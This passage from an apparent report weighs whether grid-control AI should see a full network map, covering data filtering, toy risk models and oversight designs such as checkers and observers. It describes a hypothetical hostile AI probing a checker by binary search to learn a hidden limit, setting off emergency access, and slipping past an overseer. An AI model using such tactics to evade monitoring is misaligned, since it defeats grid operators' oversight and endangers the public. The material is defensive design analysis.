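AI developers have tested a similar idea on language models by leaving hazardous text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, and the models did no worse on unrelated tests. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods.

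But the filtered models could use the missing facts when the question included a passage containing them. None of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

Later work removed more of a model's knowledge by filtering out individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

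In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and used some of them to push the model away from medical knowledge at regular intervals during training. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in its original training.

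This kind of relearning can be very cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The filtering weakened the models on viral proteins, but further training on the missing sequences restored their performance, using at most about \$80 of computing time even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than \$100 if suitable data were available. The data can cost much more. The dataset O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks, along with its related tests, cost more than \$200,000 to make.

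To retrain a grid AI, an attacker would need the map itself, but an attacker who had the map could supply it as an input without retraining. Withholding the map from the AI therefore protects the grid only while the map is hard to get elsewhere. However, a detailed map of one network should be easier to keep out of training data than information about biology or medicine, which is all over the internet.

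A model may also infer information that its developers withheld. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a language model trained further only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions. Grid controllers could do something similar with correlations between voltage measurements, as Ortmann and colleagues noted. An AI that monitors how flows change after each outage could gradually estimate how the network responds, even if nobody showed it a diagram.

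Filtering works best when developers can separate the knowledge they want to remove from the knowledge they want to keep. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the error score on medical questions rose by 4.09, while the score for biology, the closest subject they wanted to preserve, rose by 0.59. This separation is much harder on a grid, because preventing an overload requires the same knowledge as causing one.

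### The case against withholding

One objection is that withholding the map from one AI doesn't make it secret. Neighbouring operators, coordinators and planning offices all need network models, and transmission lines are hard to hide. Equipment limits, relay settings and current flows are harder for outsiders to learn. But a well-meaning AI needs many of the same details to avoid mistakes, so withholding them also has the biggest downside.

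An AI without a map is also less able to object to a bad instruction. If a confused operator gives the order to open line 1–2 in the triangle, an AI with the map and the flows can reply that this would overload the direct line. An AI with neither may obey, because dangerous and routine switching orders can look identical until someone calculates the flows. Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, which offers some reassurance about refusals in general, but a model can recognise a medical question from its subject alone.

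The third objection is that withholding the map weakens oversight. Supervisors need a picture of the wider grid to judge whether an action was sensible. They can have one without giving it to the AI, but an AI without the map can't predict distant effects, so supervisors can't test it by comparing its predictions with the results. Suppose the transfer in the triangle is 120 MW. An AI with the map could predict that opening line 1–2 will raise the flow on the direct line from 80 to 120 MW, and supervisors could check this against the meter reading afterward. Repeated errors would point to an outdated map, a software fault or possibly deception.

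I find the second objection most persuasive for an AI that switches transmission equipment and least persuasive for one that runs a single battery within fixed limits.

### Harm that needs no map

Some of the largest potential failures involve devices that have no information about the network. One example is Germany's "50.2-hertz problem". European grids run at 50 hertz, and in the mid-2000s German connection rules required small solar installations to disconnect as soon as frequency reached 50.2. High frequency means there is too much generation, so disconnecting a few panels helps. But solar power grew quickly, and by about 2011 the installations with this setting could produce several times the 3,000 MW that continental Europe holds in reserve for sudden losses of generation.

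Suppose, with invented numbers, that generation exceeds demand by 1,000 MW when frequency reaches 50.2 hertz, and 9,000 MW of solar power then disconnects at once. The 1,000 MW surplus becomes an 8,000 MW shortage, far more than the reserve can cover. Each inverter has followed its rule correctly, but they all reach the threshold together because frequency is nearly the same across the grid.

In November 2006, a disturbance split the European grid into three parts, and frequency in the north-eastern part rose well above the 50.2 hertz threshold.

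Germany changed the rule so that new inverters reduce their output gradually. Above 50.2 hertz, the reduction is

$$\Delta P = 0.4\,P\,(f - 50.2)$$

where $P$ is the output when frequency passes 50.2 and $f$ is the current frequency. At 50.3 hertz, 9,000 MW of solar power would fall by 360 MW instead of disappearing. In 2012, the government also ordered changes to more than 300,000 existing installations.

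This was a potential common-mode failure, like the fixed power factor rule in Spain. A network map wouldn't have revealed it unless the map also included the inverters' settings. Someone had to add up the generation that shared the same threshold and compare the total with the reserve.

Household appliances raise a similar concern. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who changes the electricity demand of many internet-connected appliances at once, which caused large blackouts in the worst cases. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) studied the same threat with a more detailed model of the grid's automatic protections. The attack could still split the grid or force operators to cut off some customers, but the protections prevented a complete blackout in a wide range of cases.

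If one company's AI managed a million car chargers, a faulty update could have a similar effect without an attacker. Withholding the map from every charger would not reduce this risk, which depends on how much demand a single decision can change.

### An illustrative model with 100 elements

A toy model helps to compare these considerations. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real grid. Suppose an AI can switch off 100 elements, and 3 of them are critical, meaning that the loss of any one would cause a serious outage. An AI without a map chooses $k$ elements at random. The chance that it hits at least one critical element is

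$$p_k = 1 - \binom{97}{k} \Big/ \binom{100}{k}$$

This comes to 3% for one element, 27% for ten and 88% for fifty.

Now suppose a map lets a hostile AI always hit a critical element and a well-meaning AI always avoid critical elements. Let $h$ be the chance that the AI is hostile, either because of its own aims or because someone has captured it. The map changes the chance of an outage from $p_k$, which doesn't depend on the AI's intentions, to $h$, so it reduces expected harm only if $h$ is less than $p_k$. For a single action, the break-even point is 3%. The map cuts the chance of an outage from 3% to 1% if there is a 1% chance that the AI is hostile, but raises it to 10% if there is a 10% chance.

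The break-even point rises with the AI's authority because a hostile AI that can switch many elements is already dangerous without the map. Withholding the map lowers a hostile AI's chance of success by 97 percentage points if it can switch one element, but by only 12 points if it can switch fifty. With fifty elements, then, the map is worth giving unless the AI is almost certainly hostile. An operator who worries about hostility should therefore limit authority first.

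A grid that obeys the N-1 rule has no critical single elements, so suppose instead that it has three critical pairs, with no element in more than one pair. The 100 elements form 4,950 possible pairs.

| Elements switched off together | Blind chance of an outage with 3 critical elements | Blind chance of an outage with 3 critical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 27% | 2.7% |
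| 50 | 88% | 58% |

When critical combinations are rare, a map helps a saboteur much more than it helps a careful operator. For an AI that switches two elements, the break-even chance of hostility falls from 6% to 0.06%. This is probably the best quantitative argument for withholding the map. But the argument depends on the grid meeting the N-1 rule, and the southwestern grid failed to meet it for at least 44 minutes before the 2011 blackout.

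The basic model leaves out a lot. A more general version says that a map reduces expected harm if

$$h\,D\,(s_1 - s_0) < (1-h)\,(e_0 - e_1)$$

Here $D$ is how many times worse deliberate damage is than accidental damage, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are a hostile AI's chances of success with and without the map, and $e_1$ and $e_0$ are a well-meaning AI's chances of causing an outage with and without it. The next table is again for a single action and three critical elements, with one assumption changed at a time.

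| Assumption | Break-even chance of hostility |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 3% |
| Deliberate damage is ten times worse | 0.3% |
| A well-meaning AI with a map still errs 1% of the time | 2% |
| A hostile AI without a map succeeds half the time | 5.7% |
| Operators' instructions cut a well-meaning AI's error rate without a map to 0.1% | 0.1% |
| An independent check stops 90% of harmful actions, whatever the motive | 3% |
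| The check stops 90% of honest errors, but a hostile AI evades it | 0.3% |

An independent check that works against everyone leaves the break-even point at 3%, but it cuts the chance of an outage by 90% with or without the map, which is more than most decisions about the map could achieve. Good instructions also matter, because an AI that already knows which actions to avoid gains little from a map that shows why.

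Repetition has the opposite effect, because the 3% is the risk from one action, whereas $h$ describes the AI itself. A well-meaning AI that chose one element at random on 23 separate occasions would have about a 50% chance of hitting a critical one at least once, which would raise the break-even point to about 50%. In practice, operators would probably step in long before the 23rd action, and no sensible AI would switch equipment at random.

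The model also counts only the outages that the AI causes. It leaves out how the map could help a well-meaning AI prevent outages that start with a storm or a technician's mistake, which is the main reason grid engineers want a wide view.

### Recent warnings in proportion

Nobody has a reliable estimate of $h$, and recent official warnings don't provide one. On 5 December 2026, the FBI said attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI didn't identify the attackers or say which US agencies they had targeted. "Critical infrastructure" is a broad term here that includes government and law enforcement. The warning is about computer break-ins and data theft, and Skinner's article mentions no power cuts.

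The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were fairly easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might not last. It also forecasts AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*).

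Test results give more reason for concern. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest practice network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models.

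Such models make intruders more likely to capture a grid AI, which strengthens the case for withholding the map from it. They also make intruders more likely to get the map from another computer, which makes withholding it less effective. Better security on all the systems that hold the map or can operate equipment would reduce both risks.

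## Designs that separate knowledge from authority to act

The program that has information about a grid's weak points doesn't have to be the one that operates the switches. A designer can also release only part of that information, or release it only at certain times. At least six designs lie between a full view and no view, and a real system could combine several.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
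|---|---|---|
| Read-only adviser | The whole map and live measurements | Recommendations to a person |
| Local controller with a reduced model | Its own measurements and a few numbers about the outside network | Commands to its own equipment |
| Wide-area checker | The whole map, live measurements and a controller's proposal | Approval or veto |
| Layered control | A coordinator's instructions, or local measurements alone if messages stop | Commands to local equipment |
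| Emergency access | Local data, plus wider data after a trigger | Commands to its own equipment |
| Second observer | Separate measurements, the map and a log of the AI's actions | Alarms to a person |

### A read-only adviser

In the triangle of lines, an adviser with the map could work out that the 150 MW transfer breaks the N-1 rule and recommend cutting it to 120 MW. An operator would then decide. An intruder who took over the adviser couldn't operate any equipment, as long as no connection led from the adviser back into the control network.

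CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in six other countries, covers AI used in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It recommends that the control network push data out to the AI, preferably over a one-way link, and that the AI have no standing access to the network.

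A one-way link protects the control equipment but not the operational data that a wide-area adviser needs to have collected in one place. The same guidance lists network diagrams among the data that stay valuable to attackers for a long time, and warns that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage.

The adviser can also do harm if an operator accepts every recommendation without checking it, because the adviser then has authority in practice. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it, and suggests training them to check its output against other sensors.

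An adviser's recommendations also take effect only as fast as its operator can act on them. It could have been useful in the 44 minutes before the 2011 cascade, but hardly in the 22 seconds between the Granada trip and Spain's loss of synchronism in 2025.

### A local controller with a reduced model

The controller at bus 2 could run its N-1 check with two outside figures, the flow on the direct line and a distribution factor. A coordinator can multiply them and send only the result, the extra flow the controller's line would carry if the direct line failed. At a transfer of 150 MW, the extra flow is 100 MW. The controller adds this to its own reading and compares the total with its line's limit.

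One number is still enough when the outside network has thousands of lines. For a line $l$ in the controller's area, the coordinator calculates

$$r_l = \max_k D_{l,k}\, f_k$$

where $k$ runs over the possible outside failures, $f_k$ is the flow on the element that fails, and $D_{l,k}$ is the distribution factor for line $l$. (Flows count as positive if they add to the line's present load.) The controller only has to keep its own flow plus $r_l$ within the line's limit.

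Before the controller switches a line itself, it needs to know how much more power the other lines can carry. If it opened line 1–2, 50 MW would move onto the direct line, which has only 20 MW to spare. A coordinator could send that 20 MW figure, and the controller would leave line 1–2 closed.

After seeing a few of these numbers, the controller could still infer that a parallel route exists with half the impedance of its own, because the extra flow in the triangle is always twice what it measures on its own line. The coordinator could hide this pattern by rounding the extra flow up to the nearest 25 MW. However, that would lower the largest transfer that passes the check from 120 MW to 112.5 MW, because the extra flow from any larger transfer would round up to 100 MW.

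A reduced model also inherits the errors of the full model behind it. In 2011, the reliability coordinator's model had the wrong impedance for the transformers that tripped first, so any number calculated from it would have been wrong too. The coordinator also has to choose which failures to study, and the controller can't detect if one is missing.

### A wide-area checker

Under this design, a local controller proposes an action, and a program with the whole map simulates it and approves or rejects it. The controller has no access to the map, and the checking program can't start actions. This is one way to build the independent check that greatly reduced outages in the 100-element model.

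But yes-or-no answers can leak the map's contents. Suppose a hostile controller at the power plant knows that the transfer limit is between 0 and 200 MW. The true limit is 120 MW. The controller can close in on it by proposing the middle of the remaining range each time.

| Proposed transfer (MW) | Answer | Range left (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | 100–200 |
| 150 | No | 100–150 |
| 125 | No | 100–125 |
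| 112.5 | Yes | 112.5–125 |
| 118.75 | Yes | 118.75–125 |
| 121.88 | No | 118.75–121.88 |
| 120.31 | No | 118.75–120.31 |
| 119.53 | Yes | 119.53–120.31 |

Each answer halves the range, so eight answers narrow it from 200 MW to $200/2^8 \approx 0.8$ MW. The operator therefore has to limit the number of queries. Three queries would still leave a range of 25 MW.

Counting refusals alone isn't enough to detect probing. The search above produced four, which might look suspicious, but a controller that proposed 1 MW, then 2, and so on would find the limit after 120 approvals and a single refusal. The operator could require the controller to carry out every transfer the checker approves, so that each probe visibly changes the grid. The checker could also approve transfers only in steps of 25 MW. The controller could then learn only that the limit is at least 100 MW and less than 125 MW, but the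 grid would lose 20 MW of usable transfer.

Explaining a veto creates a similar dilemma. If the checker tells the controller which line is at risk, it reveals part of the map, but if it only rejects the proposal, it doesn't help an honest controller find a better one. The checker could send the explanation to a human operator instead.

The checker can also approve two actions that are safe separately but not together. If a line has 20 MW to spare and two controllers each request 15 MW more, both requests pass, and the line ends up 10 MW over its limit. To prevent this, the checker has to reserve the capacity when it approves the first request. It also has to be fast enough, which is hard if every proposal needs a full contingency analysis. If the checker fails, either all actions are blocked or all go unchecked, so the designer has to decide in advance which actions remain available.

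### Local rules for when messages stop

In a layered design, devices follow a coordinator while its messages arrive and switch to a local rule when they don't. CISA similarly recommends that any control system using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for when to do so.

The local rule has to be safe on its own, because an attacker who can't forge a coordinator's messages may still be able to block them. It also has to suit conditions that may change after contact is lost. On the four-bus feeder, neither holding the last output nor returning to droop was safe in every case. If thousands of devices lose contact and change their output at the same time, the fallback can itself cause a common-mode failure. Staggering the change over several minutes would reduce this risk.

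### How Google's Orion contains failures

Google has built a large-scale layered system of this kind for data traffic instead of electricity. *Orion* (Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues, 2021) describes the software that controls the company's data-centre network, Jupiter, and its private long-distance network, B4. The software, also called Orion, moves routing decisions from individual switches to servers that have information about a whole group of switches, which Google calls a domain.

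Larger domains allow better routes, but a fault in one controller can do more damage. In Google's Jupiter network, each domain in the central layer must therefore contain less than 25% of that layer's switch groups. Google also divided the controller that plans routes across domains into four parts, each responsible for a quarter of the paths. The split made the software more complex, and makes routes less efficient when failures affect the four parts unevenly. Google considered dividing the network further but decided that the small gain in availability wasn't worth the added complexity.

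Information moves up through the layers in reduced form. On Google's B4 network, each domain appears to the global traffic planner as a single node, with its capacity to neighbouring nodes and its traffic totals. Google did this so that the planner could handle a very large network, not to restrict its access to information, but the design shows that a central planner can work without most of the details.

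When a link fails, the switches beside it stop using it within a few milliseconds. The domain's controller then routes traffic around the failed link, and if necessary the higher controller recalculates routes across the whole network. In tests of common failures, traffic had working paths again within a fraction of a second, while finding near-optimal routes took 35 to 43 times as long.

A wide view can also help a controller determine when to do nothing. Google's Orion classes a switch as "unknown" if it can't reach the switch but has no other sign of trouble. If only a few switches are unknown, Orion sends traffic around them. If avoiding them would remove too much capacity, it leaves the routes as they are, which Google calls "fail static". Ferguson and colleagues report that this is almost always the right response, because the fault usually lies in the control system and the switches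 are still working. They also argue that controllers with only a local view can't easily do the same, since they can't detect whether many other switches have lost contact at the same time.

As Orion matured, network downtime fell by a factor of 50 in Jupiter and 100 in B4. Google made many other improvements over the same period, including a backup control channel and a safer order for changing routes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of dividing the network into domains.

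Three outages show how the divisions can fail:

- A faulty update deleted all the routes in one domain, cutting capacity by 25%. The warning system watched for lost high-priority traffic, which needed less than a quarter of the network's capacity. It raised no alarm until the update had reached all four domains. Google now confirms that an update has worked in one domain before starting the next.
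- In 2019, a maintenance event disabled the computer clusters that ran some of the Orion software. Google had divided the network into domains but hadn't assigned the software to clusters along the same lines, so the failure was much larger than the network could withstand.
- In 2018, a program restarted and lost its stored data. Other programs couldn't distinguish missing data from empty data, and their response severely congested low-priority traffic.

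All three have counterparts on a grid. Fifty battery controllers aren't independent if they share a server and receive the same update on the same night. If the controller at bus 2 reads a missing outside number as zero, it calculates 50 + 0 = 50 MW and classifies the grid as secure.

The comparison has limits because a computer network can reroute data and resend what is lost, while grid operators mostly can't choose where power flows. Dividing the control software therefore doesn't by itself stop an overload from spreading.

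### Emergency access

An operator could keep an AI on local data and widen its view only in a crisis. This gives an intruder less time to copy the wide-area data. But a crisis leaves little time to grant access. In 2011, the first transformers tripped within 40 seconds of the line failure, so approving access by phone would have been too slow.

An automatic trigger is faster, but the AI might be able to set it off. For example, if low voltage unlocks the wider view, a hostile AI could lower the voltage in its own area. The trigger should depend on measurements that the AI can't influence.

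Access to live measurements and extra authority can expire when the emergency ends, but a copied map can't be recalled. A safer version would therefore share current flows and computed limits without sharing the map. Operators would also have to run regular drills so that the software doesn't use its wider view for the first time in an emergency.

### An independent second observer

A second observer has its own view of the grid and watches what the AI does. It can't operate equipment, though it might be able to suspend the AI's authority. Unlike the checker, it doesn't delay actions, but it can only respond after they start.

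An observer's main weakness is false alarms. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. An observer that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm every 11 days. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems, and notes that false alarms can distract operators and cause further mistakes.

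The observer must also be independent of the checker. If each misses 10% of harmful actions for unrelated reasons, only 1% get past both. That rises to at least 5% if half of each one's misses come from errors in a map they share. Giving the observer separate meters and a separately maintained map would help, but it would add another copy of the map to protect.

### What grid AI sees and does today

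Most grid AI that operators have described publicly is close to the read-only adviser. PJM, which coordinates part of the eastern US grid, uses HyperQ, a Google-built tool, to review applications from new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, explains that the tool looks for gaps in the evidence that a developer controls its proposed site. He adds that PJM isn't talking about "autonomous operation of the grid". According to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026), the Texas operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning.

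The US Energy Department is funding more ambitious tools through its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy. The first-year cohort has 297 projects across all fields, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the grid projects include tools for managing operations and supporting operators in real time.

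GridFM, a \$14.2 million, three-year project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate a billion scenarios within a day, a job that can take months or more with standard models (Harrington, 2026, *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation*). Another project, led by Arizona State University, will assess thousands of scenarios and identify those most critical for reliability (ASU News, 2026, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*).

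| System | What it sees | Can it act on the grid? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperQ at PJM | Applications from new power plants | No, it flags possible problems | PJM staff |
| ERCOT's decision support | Data on real-time grid conditions | No, it makes recommendations | Control-room operators |
| GridFM (in development) | Operational data from utilities | No, it is meant to support planning and operations | Presumably utility staff |
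| Arizona State's tool (in development) | Scenarios of demand, new technology and extreme weather | No, it identifies critical scenarios | Presumably planners |
| EPRI's aLLarMa | Alarms and network data | No, it answers questions | Control-room staff |
| EPRI's Raphson | A full planning model | Not directly, though its relay settings could reach the field | An engineer approves the scope of work |

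These organisations are restricting what AI can do far more than what it can know. That fits grid engineers' traditional view and keeps a person between the AI and the switches. But the tools' data and outputs then need protection. Arizona State's list of critical scenarios could help a saboteur choose targets as well as help a planner decide what to reinforce.

GridFM's developers plan to make the model open source, with utilities supplying operational data. CISA warns that a model may retain information from the measurements used to train it. Before releasing the trained weights, the developers would need to test whether the weights reveal anything about a particular utility's network.

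Some of these advisory systems may come close to making decisions. Catherine Jereza, an assistant secretary at the Energy Department, told Harrington that GridFM could help utilities decide instantly which customers to disconnect. She also said that AI can reduce the need for such cuts during heat waves by more than half, though this is her estimate and not a result from GridFM. If a decision has to be instantaneous, an operator has no time to examine the recommendation, so human approval becomes a formality.

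Machine learning is also moving into local devices. CISA notes that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models for jobs like detecting local faults, balancing loads and keeping equipment in a safe state. These models have a narrow view of the system but some authority to act, the opposite of the planning tools.

On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. These lists would be more useful if they also recorded which data each system can read and which equipment it can control.

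### Official guidance and operators' views

The CISA guidance recommends keeping a person involved whenever AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved a lot since the agencies published the guidance in December 2025, but it also cites attacks that manipulate an AI through its inputs, and greater capability doesn't automatically protect a model from those.

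The guidance leaves open whether AI should have a wide view or a local one. It advises operators to avoid sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside companies, but it also describes AI that supports operators' decisions, and such AI would often need that data. Its clearest advice is about authority, the direction in which data moves, and the ability to switch the AI off.

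Operators should first ask whether an established tool would do the job. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for grid operators from Idaho National Laboratory and the consultancy ScottMadden, cites data from several industries in which 95% of organisations reported little or no measurable return from AI. If an AI brings little benefit, even a small risk from giving it a wide-area view is hard to justify.

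North America's mandatory grid security standards, set by NERC, don't yet settle the matter. Most of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it, a commentary on Energy Central notes. NERC has a roadmap for updating them, and *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the new risks the roadmap is meant to test them against. The roadmap recommends possible changes to the standards, new security guidance and continued monitoring of risks, according to the American Public Power Association. It also warns that a growing share of control equipment, including some solar and wind plants and systems run by third parties, falls outside the stricter standards. Local AI controllers could well be installed on such equipment.

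For *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The group saw automation as essential for an increasingly volatile grid but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with outdated systems and too many tools contributed to their hesitation. The survey is very small and asked about automation in general, but the complaint about too many tools matters for any adviser, because its warnings can't help if nobody opens the page they appear on, as happened in 2011.

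### Tests for a designer

CISA recommends testing AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that aren't in service, and finally on the live system. Simulations are enough to start comparing how much an AI should know. Each test below can expose a different weakness.

The tester should cut one communication link, then all of them, and should also cut communication in only one direction. Some cuts should come halfway through an update, when one party has the new schedule and the other doesn't. The tester should change demand after each cut, because a fallback that holds the last output can appear to work perfectly until demand changes. The tester should measure how long the devices take to detect the cut, whether the grid stays within its limits, and what happens when the link returns.

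**The tester should feed the controller stale data.** Suppose the transfer in the triangle rises from 90 to 150 MW over six minutes, while the outside number sent to bus 2 stays frozen at its first value, 60 MW. The controller calculates 50 + 60 = 110 MW and detects no problem, but the true result is 150 MW. A timestamp would let the controller correct for the delay. If the transfer can't rise by more than 10 MW a minute, the outside number can't rise by more than about 6.7 MW a minute, so the controller should add 6.7 MW for each minute of the number's age. After six minutes this adds 40 MW and gives the correct 150 MW. The tester should also try sending zeros, blanks and no message, to check that the controller treats each differently.

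**Measure the loss against a full view.** The designer runs the same cases with no control, with the restricted design and with a controller that has the whole map and all the measurements. If the costs are $C_0$, $C_r$ and $C_f$, the share of the possible benefit that the restricted design achieves is

$$\frac{C_0 - C_r}{C_0 - C_f}$$

The inverters that used only their own voltage in the campus simulation score about 84% on this measure. But an average can hide rare failures like the one on the four-bus feeder, so the designer should also count the cases in which the design with the full view kept the grid within its limits and the restricted design didn't. The comparison should include network layouts the AI hasn't seen before.

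A tester given only the measurements, messages and query answers that the AI receives can try to predict flows and limits outside the AI's area. If the predictions are good, the design isn't withholding much from the AI.

The designer should test the overseer, whether a person or a program, by having it review a log of normal actions with some harmful ones mixed in, without telling it how many. The designer should record how many harmful actions it catches, how many harmless ones it flags, and whether it responds before the damage would be done. An overseer that catches all 30 planted actions could still miss about 10% in the long run. To support a claim that it misses no more than 1%, it would have to catch about 300 out of 300. These figures assume that the planted actions resemble the real ones. A hostile AI would look for actions that the overseer is likely to miss, so some of the planted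 actions should come from a tester who has the map and has studied how the overseer works.
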